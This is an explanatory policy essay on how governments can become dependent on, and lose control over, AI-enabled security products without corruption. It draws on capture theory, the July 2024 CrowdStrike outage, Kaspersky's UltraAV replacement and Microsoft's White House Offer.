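# How One Vendor's AI Security Product Could Capture a Government's Cybersecurity Without Corrupt Officials

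## What does capture without corruption mean?

Much of the software that defends government computer networks comes from private companies. These products monitor networks for signs of an attack and alert staff, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide which warnings matter and how to respond. Capture here means that a government keeps its legal authority over its cyber defences but cannot inspect, overrule or replace such a product quickly enough to matter without the vendor's help. This can happen to a national government or to the government of a US state.

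Even when no official is corrupt, a series of reasonable decisions can leave a government unable to act without its supplier. Suppose a state suffers a ransomware attack and buys a monitoring product to prevent another. The product works, so the state extends it to more agencies. It saves labour, so the state leaves two analysts' posts vacant. When the contract runs out, changing supplier would mean months of weaker protection, so the state renews. An auditor who looked at any one of these decisions would find it lawful and well justified.

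A dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic raised a related problem, though it concerned a general-purpose AI model and not a security product. Anthropic refused to let its model, Claude, be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. The ban on Anthropic's products in federal agencies included a six-month phase-out, and the administration later softened it. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that the government would have been badly placed to respond even if Claude had been as dangerous as the department alleged. The phase-out is ambiguous evidence for this, because Goodwin and Salem also take it as a sign that the security concern was not very serious, and a government in real alarm might have moved faster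 and accepted the disruption.

### The tools and the people who choose them

An endpoint is any workstation, phone or server on a network. An endpoint agent is security software that runs on each one, usually with very high privileges, because it has to see what other programs are doing and be able to stop them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) joins these agents into one system. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (OMB, 2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, pressed federal agencies to adopt EDR, which it defines as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data combined with automated, rule-based response and analysis. If a clerk's laptop starts encrypting thousands of files overnight, an EDR system can report it and cut the laptop off from the network before staff respond.

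A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs, the records that devices and programs keep of their activity, from across the whole network. It searches them with rules and filters and raises an alert when something looks wrong. This description comes from *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance for executives that Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, released with US and other partners. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software carries out prepared "playbooks" when an alert arrives, for instance by isolating the machine where the trouble began. The alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that works out which are real and responds.

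A badly tuned SIEM produces too many false alarms or misses a real attack, and a badly tuned SOAR can disrupt public services by acting against normal traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore tells executives to expect several people to work on these systems full time and to keep adjusting them as the network changes. Because such staff are hard to find and keep, an outside provider is attractive, though the guidance warns that outsourcing can leave gaps in what the customer sees. Most SIEM vendors also charge by the volume of data, and customers tend to feed in more of it over the years. *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addresses the same material to organisations looking to buy the platforms.

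Several offices share the decision to buy. A chief information officer (CIO) runs the technology of a government or agency. A chief information security officer (CISO) defends it and usually decides what kind of tool it needs. The procurement office makes the purchase and ensures that it follows the law. The legislature approves the money and can rule out suppliers, as Congress did when the 2019 defence authorisation act limited purchases from certain Chinese companies. Central offices also direct US federal agencies. In May 2026, OMB replaced its 2021 rules on security logs, and agency CISOs must now submit a logging plan to OMB and CISA (Federal News Network, *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements*, 2026).

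OMB's 2021 memorandum on EDR gave agencies six duties, including looking for gaps in their coverage within 120 days, giving CISA access to their EDR systems, and arranging with their finance officers to fund the tool through its lifespan. It did not require a plan for replacing the tool. Other rules may require one, and the omission is understandable because OMB wanted agencies protected quickly. But it shows how each office can do its job well without anyone asking whether the government could manage without the product in five years.

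### From adoption to capture

A hypothetical US state illustrates the four stages: adoption, dependence, lock-in and capture. During adoption, the state's technology department installs a new EDR product on 4,000 laptops and keeps the old antivirus software running alongside it. If the product disappoints, the department can cancel it and lose little more than the fee.

A government begins to depend on the product when its work would stop or get worse without it. Suppose the product's AI sorts overnight alerts so well that the security operations center (SOC) gives up its night shift. If the product fails one night, nobody reads the alerts until morning. This kind of dependence is ordinary and often worth having, like the government's dependence on its electricity company.

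Lock-in occurs when switching vendors would cost more than it saves. A rival offers an equally good product for $400,000 a year less, which would save the state $1.2 million over a three-year contract. To switch, the state would have to rewrite its playbooks, retrain its security operations center, convert years of logs and accept weaker protection during the change. It estimates this switching cost at $2 million. On these numbers, the state is right to stay with the incumbent, the vendor already installed, and staying may well be the right choice again in three years.

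Once a state is captured, money is no longer the main obstacle to changing or replacing the product. For example, an update might cause the product to misidentify hospital equipment as intruders and cut it off from the network. The state has the legal right to order a change or end the contract. But the vendor runs the online console that controls the relevant setting, and the state's own staff can't find out why the product is doing this and have no replacement ready, so they have to wait for the vendor's engineers.

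Lock-in does not have to lead to capture. A state that cannot afford to leave a vendor may still keep its own copy of the logs and a working off-switch. A government avoids capture if it can inspect, overrule and replace the product within a set time, by a route the vendor does not control. To inspect it, officials need records of what the product did and why, stored where the vendor cannot alter them. To overrule it, they need to be able to reverse its actions with their own credentials, for example by reconnecting a server. To replace it, they need another product or a manual fallback that they have tested. The set time depends on the task. A hospital may need its server back within the hour, while a few months may be soon enough for a new supplier. An independent route matters most in a dispute, because an off-switch inside the vendor's console works only while the vendor keeps the customer's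 account open.

The federal government's position with Claude gives a mixed result on this test. The phase-out at least set a date for replacement, but inspection was harder. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon had all built Claude into products that agencies already used. Goodwin and Salem also point out that nobody can readily tell later which software programmers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So an agency could not have drawn up a complete list of what it had to remove.

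There is no recorded case of a government going through all four stages with a security product. The full sequence is a scenario, and the evidence covers only its parts, such as how governments buy, what happens when a widely used product fails, and what customers can do when a supplier withdraws. Even if there were good evidence for every part, the whole sequence could still be uncommon. For example, if half of all adoptions led to dependence, half of those to lock-in and half of those to capture, one adoption in eight would end in capture, but nobody has measured the real proportions.

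### Theories of influence without bribery

Economists, lawyers and political theorists have long tried to explain how private interests sway public decisions without bribing anyone. Most of their theories are about regulators and legislators, and some apply better than others to a government buying software.

In his classic 1971 article on regulators, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler argued that as a rule an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. Firms want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. They tend to value control over entry more than cash, because newcomers would soon arrive to share a subsidy. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Readers now identify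 the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although the phrase does not appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In purchasing, a tender whose technical requirements match one vendor's product keeps rivals out much as a licence would.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, hold claims of capture to a stricter standard. They define capture as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause it. Profit to the industry is not sufficient evidence, because bureaucratic drift, coincidence or error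 could also explain it.

A government that has gradually come to rely on one vendor does not meet this definition. It is the vendor's customer, not its regulator, and the reliance can develop without anyone intending it, even if the vendor's sales team wants only a bigger contract. Research on AI companies' political influence does not directly address this situation either. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture, drawn from 100 articles about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Those cases concern rulemaking, so they are weak evidence about how agencies buy software.

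The theory's distinction between strong and weak capture does carry over. Moss and Carpenter, in the conclusion to the same volume, treat capture as almost always a matter of degree. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, while weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Similarly, a state may be unable to get rid of a security product that still protects it far better than nothing would.

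Stigler's critics reply that officials' beliefs usually matter more than bought favours. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article urges scholars to find out what information regulators receive, which of it they find credible, and why. The legal scholar James Kwak's answer is cultural capture, which can produce the outcomes of traditional capture without corruption, according to Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three channels: regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people they look up to, and people in their social circle. In one anecdote, a team setting up the new US consumer finance bureau visits a large financial institution, and an executive introduces himself to someone he takes for one of the visitors. That person, an employee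 of the agency that supervised the bank, replies, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak remarks in a footnote that these concepts could apply to other government actors, and people who buy security software are plausible candidates. A CISO may have learned the job on the vendor's products, may have worked for the vendor and may hope to return. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to show that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people form beliefs for many reasons at once, and much of the experimental support comes from games in which volunteers divide small sums of money. The concept is also unsettled. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms. Cultural capture may help explain why nobody suggests leaving the vendor in the early years, when leaving is cheap.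 It explains less later, when leaving costs $2 million regardless of what the CISO thinks of the vendor.

Institutional corruption does not require a corrupt official either. The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea by contrast with bribery. In *Two Concepts of Corruption*, Thompson (2013) argues that a bribe does nothing for the institution, whereas the benefit in institutional corruption is directly useful for the institution's own purposes. Thompson (2018) adds in *Theories of Institutional Corruption* that the giver typically gets access more than any particular decision, and that the link between the benefit and the access tends to subvert legitimate procedures, whatever anyone's motive. The model case is the Keating Five, US senators who intervened with regulators on behalf of a savings-and-loan businessman who had contributed to their campaigns. Senators have to raise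 money and are supposed to help constituents, and the damage came from the way these two activities were combined.

Some dealings between governments and vendors would fit this description well. A vendor might give a state free training and threat reports, which the SOC needs, while the vendor's engineers sit in on the meetings where the state plans its next purchase. No one profits personally, yet the arrangement tends to undermine fair competition. Thompson's remedy is to get the benefit from another source, since the institution cannot do without it. But a state can also buy through an open competition, give the vendor no special access, and still end up locked in.

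Law professor Lawrence Lessig's concept of dependence corruption sounds closer still. It describes an institution that has developed a dependence other than the intended one, as when members of Congress, who should depend on the people alone, come to depend on campaign donors. But in *Institutional Corruption Defined*, Lessig (2013) limits institutional corruption to influence that is both systemic and "strategic", meaning that somebody uses it to divert the institution from its purpose. A vendor that gave a product away to make leaving expensive might qualify, and Microsoft's offer of free security upgrades to federal agencies, known as the White House Offer, raises that question. A series of unplanned renewals would not qualify. The philosopher Seumas Miller calls decline that nobody intends "corrosion". His main example, as Thompson reports it, is a court system whose service declines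 as it loses funding over several decades, perhaps without anyone noticing. Corrosion is a better name than corruption for a slide into capture, but it does not explain how the slide happens.

Part of the explanation is the limit on what the buyer can know. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a field so complex that officials find it very hard to develop their own expertise. The firm knows what each policy would do, and the agency can learn this only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The model is theoretical and concerns regulators, not software purchasing, but a state that judges a security product by the vendor's own dashboard is in much the same position as McCarty's agency. The state can also pay an outsider to test the product, provided the outsider can properly examine the data the product receives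 and the actions it takes.

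## What can an AI security product see and do?

An EDR product has much the same powers over a computer as the computer's administrators, and each power could do damage through a mistake or deliberate misuse.

### The powers and their uses

The product's most basic power is to read activity on every machine. On Windows, security products usually do this from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has complete control over the rest of the computer. Ordinary applications run in "user mode", with much less access. Sophos, a British security company, has listed five Windows kernel drivers (programs that run inside the kernel) in its product. One loads early in start-up, two intercept file and program activity, and two intercept network activity. Timing is a major reason to work in the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, told the trade publication Channel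 Dive that a kernel driver can examine a new program and end it before it does anything. Software in user mode is notified only afterwards, when a short-lived malicious program may already have finished.

Software in this position can also read the files it protects. When the U.S. Department of Commerce banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky in June 2024, it argued that Kaspersky must comply with requests from Russian intelligence, and that kernel access would let its engineers inspect customers' files or redirect data to servers in Russia. Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately obtain sensitive data on Americans. The department answered that the company's leaders could change its internal data policies at will. Its argument was based on what the software made possible and did not depend on proof that Kaspersky had done any of it.

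Endpoint agents send much of what they observe to a central store of logs, where analysts can connect events on different machines. An odd log-in on one laptop may mean nothing until an analyst sees the same account copying files from a server in another city. CISA has access to federal agencies' EDR systems for the same purpose, under the 2021 White House memorandum. But the collected logs would also help an intruder find their way around the network. The Commerce Department listed what Kaspersky's cloud service could gather from a device, including its location, its running programs, certain websites visited and the names of user accounts. Threat indicators guided what the service collected. Kaspersky could change them every day and treated them as proprietary, so a customer could hardly know in advance what the software would look for.

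Attackers often log in with stolen passwords, so security products monitor user accounts as well as machines. Microsoft sells a sensor, Defender for Identity, that runs on domain controllers, the servers that hold an organisation's accounts and verify its users. By default the sensor acts with the rights of the server's system account, so it can disable an account that an attacker has taken over. If someone misdirected the sensor, it could also lock out employees, including the administrators who would have to undo the damage.

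Blocking programs is the traditional job of antivirus software. Microsoft also lets security staff restrict which programs a suspect machine may run. Blocking can stop ransomware before it encrypts anything, but a wrong rule could also stop a legitimate program, such as payroll software.

If blocking is not enough, the product can isolate the whole machine. Microsoft's training page *Explain device actions* says isolation helps prevent an attacker from controlling the machine and going further. The machine loses its network connection, but Microsoft keeps the link to its Defender service open so that staff can still investigate and release it. Isolating a clerk's laptop by mistake wastes a morning's work, but isolating a server that dispatches ambulances could kill people, and staff would have to release the server through the vendor's service.

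Security staff also need to run commands remotely, because a small team may look after thousands of machines in dozens of buildings. In what Microsoft calls a live response session, an analyst can collect evidence from a distant computer and run scripts on it. Anyone who misused such a session could copy or delete files much as an administrator could. Only users with the customer's permission can run the more powerful commands. Microsoft's *Understanding managed response* describes a service that lets customers have Microsoft's own experts isolate machines and quarantine files, on any device the customer has not excluded.

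The update channel, through which a vendor sends new code, rules or models to installed products, gives the vendor control over the product's other capabilities. Security products need this channel because attackers keep changing their methods, and old rules will miss new attacks. The US Commerce Department saw a danger that Kaspersky could use its channel to install malicious software, or could withhold updates from selected customers and leave them exposed to attacks that other customers' products would catch. Withholding updates would be harder to notice, since the product would appear to be running normally. The channel also limits what a government can learn from testing a product before purchase, because an update may change how the product behaves.

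### How much the software does alone

Security products have for years used machine learning to recognise malicious files and behaviour. More recently, vendors have begun selling AI that takes over decisions from analysts, starting with which alerts deserve attention.

Charlotte AI, a tool from the US security company CrowdStrike, assesses alerts from Falcon, the company's EDR product. It gives each alert a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation, according to its product page, *Charlotte AI*. The tool can also close low-risk alerts by itself, which saves more than 40 hours of work a week on average, or about one full-time post, according to a company announcement in Intelligent CISO, *CrowdStrike announces availability of agentic AI, Charlotte AI Detection Triage*.

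CrowdStrike puts the tool's accuracy at over 98 per cent, measured by how often its verdicts match those of CrowdStrike's own expert analysts. If a state's alerts resemble the ones in this comparison, those analysts could disagree with up to 20 verdicts a day in a SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day. Dismissing a real attack is a far more serious error than escalating a harmless alert, but the accuracy figure does not separate the two.

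AI can also decide when to contain an attack. In 2026 Microsoft added automatic isolation of workstations to Defender, its security suite, and published a case from QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. Defender took 102 seconds to connect its first serious alerts and select a response. Within 128 seconds of the first detection, it had taken the computer off the network without any action by an analyst. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the machine, although this is a success that the company chose to publish.

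Microsoft says it holds these decisions to 99 per cent precision, so about one isolation in a hundred would hit a machine that was not under attack. A state with 200 automatic isolations a year could expect about two mistakes. Microsoft limits the damage by ending each isolation automatically after a time and by letting staff release the machine sooner. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) also carried a warning about deliberate misuse. The SANS Institute, a security training body, said attackers might in certain conditions turn the function against an organisation's own user accounts.

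General-purpose AI models can now also find vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers in. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical ones in every major operating system and browser on its own. The paper suggests that AI may already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Organisations may therefore want a model to write the fixes too, and perhaps install them. But a faulty fix could break a working system, so somebody has to test it first. A list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker. Commerce made a similar point about Kaspersky, whose worldwide virus scanning gave it early knowledge of flaws in other companies' software and a list of the devices that ran it.

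The consequences of an error depend heavily on whether the software can act without a person. By default, CrowdStrike's prebuilt agents only provide information, summaries and recommendations. The customer can choose which actions need approval and which run without it. Suppose Charlotte AI flags a tax server as compromised at 3 a.m. On the default setting, the analyst on duty reads a recommendation and isolates the server by hand. If isolation requires approval, the software has it ready for the analyst to confirm. If it doesn't, the server is already offline when the analyst looks at the screen.

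Microsoft leans towards action without approval. Automatic containment was on by default when Microsoft brought it to endpoints in 2023, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023), and Microsoft now recommends that customers let the software remedy threats automatically. Customers can choose a "semi" setting instead, but Defender's automatic attack disruption still needs no manual approval. To exempt a group of machines, the customer has to set that group to no automated response, which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices. A CISO who picked "semi" without reading the documentation closely might wrongly believe that staff approved every serious action.

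A state has good reason to let the product act without approval, because attackers can move very quickly. CrowdStrike reports that the fastest criminal intruders of 2025 needed 27 seconds to break out from the first machine they entered. No analyst could read an alert and approve a response in that time, and even Defender's 128 seconds at QNET would have been too slow. Most intruders take longer than 27 seconds, so a state could reasonably allow automatic isolation for office laptops and require approval for hospital servers.

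Such choices depend on being able to turn the AI off. *Adopting an AI-Enhanced Risk-Based Approach for Cybersecurity Efficiency*, a white paper from ATARC, a US non-profit that brings officials and technology companies together, reports complaints from federal practitioners that agencies often cannot disable the AI in a commercial product without losing key features. The practitioners also suggested treating AI agents like junior staff, with supervision and limited authority until they have earned more.

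### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of its customers' computers with a small update to Falcon. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a counting error, unrelated to AI, that had gone unnoticed for five months.

CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of Falcon's endpoint agent, which it calls the sensor. Between releases, it sends out "channel files", which contain new rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. The sensor reads these rules as configuration data, so CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the sensor's code.

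In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks that abuse the mechanisms Windows programs use to communicate with each other. The definition for the new rules listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look there. The first few sets of rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted anything in that position and worked without trouble.

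One of the two new rules in the July update did require a specific value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed it, because CrowdStrike had also built the checker on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The company then sent the file to customers without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines would have received it first. The next time Windows notified a sensor of communication between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st value and accessed memory that it should not have. This error in an ordinary application would usually crash only that application, but Falcon was running in the kernel, so Windows crashed too.

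More than 8 million Windows machines failed, Channel Dive reported. Many restarted repeatedly or booted into recovery mode. The failures hit hospitals, emergency services, government agencies, airlines, banks and stock exchanges. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion. Machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use that channel file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*.

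CrowdStrike corrected the file, but computers that could not start Windows properly could not reliably download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of its level before the update. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service may have been lower. Hospitals and agencies may also still have had a backlog of work after their sensors came back online.

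Testing by customers would probably not have prevented the outage. A state that had examined the new sensor in February would have found it working, since the rule that exposed the fault did not yet exist. Microsoft's certification had the same limit, because CrowdStrike submits each new sensor release with the channel files of that date. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the fault to run code or gain extra privileges. But the outage showed how far a vendor's honest mistake can spread through an update channel in a single day.

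### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks. The sensor now checks how many values it has before it reads them, and CrowdStrike tests every field of every rule type with specific values. It also sends new rules to small groups of machines first and widens the rollout only if nothing goes wrong. Most importantly for a government, it now lets customers choose where and when these updates arrive. A state could put them on twenty test machines in the morning and on its hospital servers in the evening, though the hospitals would spend the day without the newest protection.

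Since April 2025, Microsoft has set stricter requirements for other security vendors that want to keep the right to sign antivirus drivers for Windows. SecurityWeek reported that vendors in Microsoft's partner programme must also release updates gradually and monitor the effects. In August 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, which its *Preparing for what’s next* (2025) describes as a way to send repairs to computers that cannot start Windows after a widespread failure. This should shorten a repeat of the July 2024 outage, and it also gives Microsoft another way to update its customers' machines.

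Microsoft's larger project is to move security software out of the kernel. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a version of Windows's security interfaces that lets antivirus and endpoint products run in user mode, as ordinary applications do. A fault like CrowdStrike's would then crash the security product and leave Windows running. Microsoft gave selected vendors a private preview in mid-2025, but said in November 2025 that it would continue to support other companies' kernel drivers.

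Progress has been slow for technical reasons. Security software in user mode has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware has a fair chance of shutting it down first. User-mode security software is also slower, and customers may turn off protections if their computers become sluggish. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told Channel Dive that the most likely outcome was a mixture, with some functions staying in the kernel. Microsoft had given no date for finished interfaces, and participating vendors had signed non-disclosure agreements, so buyers could learn little about the planned changes.

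Moving a security product entirely into user mode would make accidental crashes less severe, but the product could still isolate machines, disable accounts and receive new instructions from its vendor, because customers buy it to do those things.

### Kaspersky's replacement of its own software

Two months after the CrowdStrike outage, Kaspersky used its update channel to replace its antivirus software on US customers' computers with a different product called UltraAV. The Commerce Department had banned Kaspersky from updating its antivirus products in the United States starting 29 September 2024, so the company made a deal with an American company, Pango Group, to take over its US customers.

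The switch began on 17 September and went out in waves, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*. On Windows, an update removed Kaspersky's software and installed UltraAV. It affected nearly 1 million machines, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. One user who had found an unfamiliar program on a computer that morning wrote, "Nearly had a heart attack." Some users had trouble removing UltraAV, and a few complained that it reinstalled itself after a restart. Pango said only a small number of customers had such problems and that it was issuing patches.

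Both companies said they had told customers in advance. Kaspersky had sent emails from 5 September, and customers could avoid the switch by cancelling their subscriptions. But in one of those emails, Kaspersky said only that UltraAV would send instructions for activating a new account, which suggested that customers would have to do something themselves. Mac and Android phone users did have to set up the new product, as Neowin's *Kaspersky users suddenly finding "UltraAV" automatically installed on their PC, here's why* reported, but Windows users got it automatically.

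Pango's defence was that any extra step would have left many people without protection. This is plausible, since many users ignore messages from their antivirus software, and Kaspersky could no longer send them updates after the deadline. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, drew a different lesson, writing in a post quoted by SecurityWeek that Kaspersky "had total control of your machine".

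The episode showed that a vendor can use its update channel to install a different product that its customers did not choose. Many of them had never heard of the company it came from. The vendor needed only a commercial agreement and the access that customers had already granted.

The switch covered only consumer products. A government that manages its machines centrally would normally have more control over what its vendors install. It could hold back an update, for example, as CrowdStrike's customers now can. But the vendor builds that control into its own product and decides which kinds of update it covers.

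## How does one product get in without open competition?

A vendor has none of these powers over a government's machines until the government installs its product. In principle, the vendor must first win a competition. The government writes down what it needs and invites proposals. Its staff score the proposals under a set procedure, pick a winner and negotiate a contract that sets out each side's obligations. Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government?* outlines this process but adds that reforms will fail if they ignore how governments actually make purchases.

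A competition makes an agency define its needs before it gets used to any one product. It also gives the agency more bargaining power than it will probably have again, because every bidder could still lose the contract. But competitions are slow, and an agency that has just suffered a break-in may not want to wait.

### Lawful ways around a competition

The simplest way in is a free trial, because an agency may not need to hold a tender for a product it isn't paying for. Trials can help competition if the agency tests several products side by side. But if it tests only one, its staff will know that product well and will have connected it to their other systems by the time anyone asks for bids.

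A vendor can also add a product to a contract it already holds. A state that buys its email and word processing from one company might accept that company's security tools through a contract amendment, at little extra cost. Specialist security firms would then have no tender to bid on.

Federal agencies may also accept donated services if both sides agree in writing that the donor will not be paid, according to ProPublica, a US non-profit news organisation. A vendor's engineers can therefore install a product and train its users before the agency decides to buy it.

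Under a cooperative contract, one government negotiates the terms and others can buy on the same terms. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) describes an agreement that lets state departments buy Claude at half price. Cities and counties can get the same price, along with free training and technical help. A small county gets a better deal than it could negotiate alone, but it also accepts the vendor the state chose. The state has more influence over which vendor a county uses when it also pays for the product, as New York does with security tools for its counties.

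Agencies can also skip a competition when they are in a hurry or believe that only one vendor can meet their needs. For smaller purchases, a federal contracting officer may approach a single vendor after deciding that only one is reasonably available, under a rule quoted in GovForum's *HHS to award contract for Data and Analytic Support* (2026). In September 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) used both arguments to buy an AI tool that redacts documents before public release. It wrote that its backlog of requests and risk of lawsuits ruled out "even limited competition", and it gave other firms a week to respond. If ransomware had just disabled its hospitals' computers, a state could make a far stronger case for haste.

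### The White House Offer

Microsoft combined several of these methods after the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in late 2020. Russian state hackers had used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from US agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. ProPublica found that a Microsoft engineer had warned about the flaw for years.

At the time, many federal employees used a Microsoft licence called G3. Microsoft reserved its advanced security tools for the G5 licence, which had a retail price nearly 60 per cent higher. Microsoft had tried for years to sell the upgrade, but officials were reluctant to pay more because other vendors already supplied some of the same protection.

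After members of Congress criticised Microsoft for charging extra for basic security, the company offered agencies a free one-year trial of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Fewer agencies accepted than Microsoft had hoped, which Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, called a "lesson learned".

The White House then asked Microsoft for something to announce at a cybersecurity summit in August 2021. Officials wanted the company to include its advanced security tools in the government's existing licences. Microsoft didn't want to give them away permanently, so it offered them free for up to a year, with consultants to install them. At the summit its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Microsoft staff called the package the White House Offer.

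Agencies had to install Advanced Audit themselves, a problem the consultants were meant to solve. In one proposal that ProPublica saw, they would work inside an agency, with government desks, phones and network access, to get the products running and teach employees to use them. Former salespeople said this would make the upgrades "sticky". A Microsoft vice president asked for forecasts of which defence customers would start paying when the free period ended. Microsoft replied that companies in nearly every industry make forecasts.

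Microsoft salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping other companies' security products, since G5 now did the same jobs. An upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more, according to Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson. Dropping the older products spared an agency from paying twice for the same function, but it also removed the easiest replacements for Microsoft's. With so many tools in one bundle, the agency had less reason to hold another competition, an effect sales staff called "taking opportunities off the street".

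Former salespeople said that all the Defense Department customers that accepted the offer, including every branch of the military, began paying for G5 when they renewed their agreements in 2022 and 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did too. The sales teams also expected the upgrades to increase the government's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which charges for storage and computing power.

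### Was the offer legal, and why did agencies renew?

Federal purchasing rules bar government employees from accepting gratuities from a company that wants government business. Officials usually apply this ban to personal gifts such as meals or sports tickets. James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, argued that it could also cover the White House Offer. He compared the offer to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet of cars for a year in the hope of selling the agency the fleet. He knew of no earlier case that had interpreted the ban this way.

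Microsoft had written agreements for the free consulting, but it treated the free software as "a 100% discount" on customers' existing contracts, which Faehl described as a common kind of investment. Eve Lyon, who spent four decades as a federal procurement lawyer, thought the consulting agreements might be technically legal but that they did not make the arrangement right.

Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, said Microsoft's actions might be "exclusionary conduct", meaning that a dominant company shuts out rivals other than by offering a better product. Microsoft said it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems, and at first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the deal for such concerns. In fact there had been one phone call, between Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Tim Wu, an adviser to President Biden. Wu said the White House had no power to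 approve anything on antitrust grounds, and Microsoft then described the call as informal.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, suggested that the government consider restricting free IT services so that a vendor cannot use an expensive giveaway to get a foothold. Such a limit would also have slowed help that agencies urgently needed. These criticisms are all lawyers' opinions, not court findings.

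Microsoft said its only goal was to answer the administration's urgent request for better security. Faehl said that agencies could have chosen other vendors, and that they kept the upgrades because the products performed well. The Defense Department said it had followed the law and tested products from several vendors, but it would not name the vendors. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, denied any favouritism towards Microsoft and said, "we knew it worked".

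Much of the inside story comes from eight former Microsoft employees, most of them anonymous. Sondhi, who spoke on the record, now works for Trellix, a competitor that says it lost federal business after the deals. Salespeople may also exaggerate how cleverly they planned a success. If the former employees are right about Microsoft's purpose, the offer fits Lessig's idea of strategic influence, even though nobody has accused an official of taking anything for personal gain.

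Microsoft does not dispute that it gave G5 away for a limited time and sent consultants to install it. The main disagreement is about why customers stayed. They may have found the product good or too much trouble to remove, and the renewals alone do not show which. SolarWinds had also made officials more willing to pay for security. But the Advanced Audit trial was free and came after SolarWinds, and few agencies joined it, so the consultants probably increased the number of agencies that installed G5. This does not show that they made it impossible to leave.

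Microsoft has since made a similar offer to rural hospitals, with a free year of the private-sector equivalent of G5.

### Nearly free AI for federal agencies

In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, agreed several AI deals under a programme called OneGov. ProPublica compares these deals with the White House Offer and lists their prices: $1 for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 47 cents for Google's Gemini and 42 cents for xAI's Grok. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, but sources differ on whether that was per user (FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, Will, 2026) or per month (Anthropic's *Public sector FAQs*). The package lasted a year and included technical support to help agencies adopt the model quickly, according to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches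 of government*.

*Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reports that Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI, told the Government Accountability Office that the agreements evaded competition and pricing rules and would lead to lock-in. Ask Sage also complained that the deals ran through a reseller, Carahsoft, contrary to GSA's own strategy, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*. Ask Sage had its own interest in objecting, since a company can hardly compete with a price of $1.

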